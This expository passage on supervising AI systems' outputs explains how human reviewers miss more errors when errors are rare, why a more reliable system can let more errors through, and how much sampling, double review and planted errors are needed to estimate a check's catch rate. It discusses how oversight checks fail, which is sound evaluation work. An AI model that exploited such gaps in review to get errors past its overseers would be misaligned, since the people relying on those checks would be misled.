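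A more reliable system can therefore be harder to supervise. In the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, participants missed 7 percent of tools when tools were common and 30 percent when they were rare. If the same rates applied to errors in 10,000 outputs, reviewers would miss 350 of 5,000 errors from a system that is wrong half the time, and 30 of 100 from one that is 99 percent reliable. Fewer errors would still get through with the more reliable system, but its reviewers would read about 140 outputs for every error they found, compared with about two for the less reliable one.

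In principle, lowering the error rate could even let more errors through. If a system errs 2 percent of the time and reviewers catch 90 percent of its errors, 0.2 percent of its outputs are uncaught errors. If the error rate halves and reviewers relax enough to catch only 70 percent, the figure rises to 0.3 percent. This happens whenever the share of errors that reviewers miss grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. Wolfe and colleagues' figures are far from that point, but a firm could reach it by halving its review staff after a good year.

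### Evidence that a check is good enough

To measure d, the firm must examine outputs that passed the check as well as those that raised an alarm, because the check may have missed some errors. By the 3/n rule, showing that a check catches at least 99 percent of errors takes about 300 errors, all of them caught. If the system errs 1 percent of the time, finding that many means independently examining about 30,000 outputs. If the firm only wants to know how many errors reach its customers, it can examine a random sample of the outputs that passed. Finding no errors in a sample of about 3,000 would show that fewer than one in 1,000 of those outputs are wrong.

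Even careful examiners disagree about whether an agent run contains a mistake. Rahman and colleagues had two people read each run separately, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.77, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A third person had to settle the differences. A check that seems to miss 1 percent of errors may therefore miss more or fewer, depending on who was right.

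Planting errors to see how many are caught takes less work. Airport scanners occasionally show staff false images of weapons, which measures how many they catch and keeps weapons from becoming too rare in their work. The estimate is imprecise if few errors are planted. Hè and Apostolaki's result of 48 out of 50 is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 86 to 99.5 percent. If 1 percent of outputs are wrong, the share of all outputs that are wrong and get through could then be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.14 percent.

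Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, and a check that catches 99 errors in 100 may miss the one that deletes the database. A network operator can reduce both risks by replaying the changes that caused its worst outages and counting how many the check would have stopped. It should also replay past changes that worked and count how many the check would have blocked.
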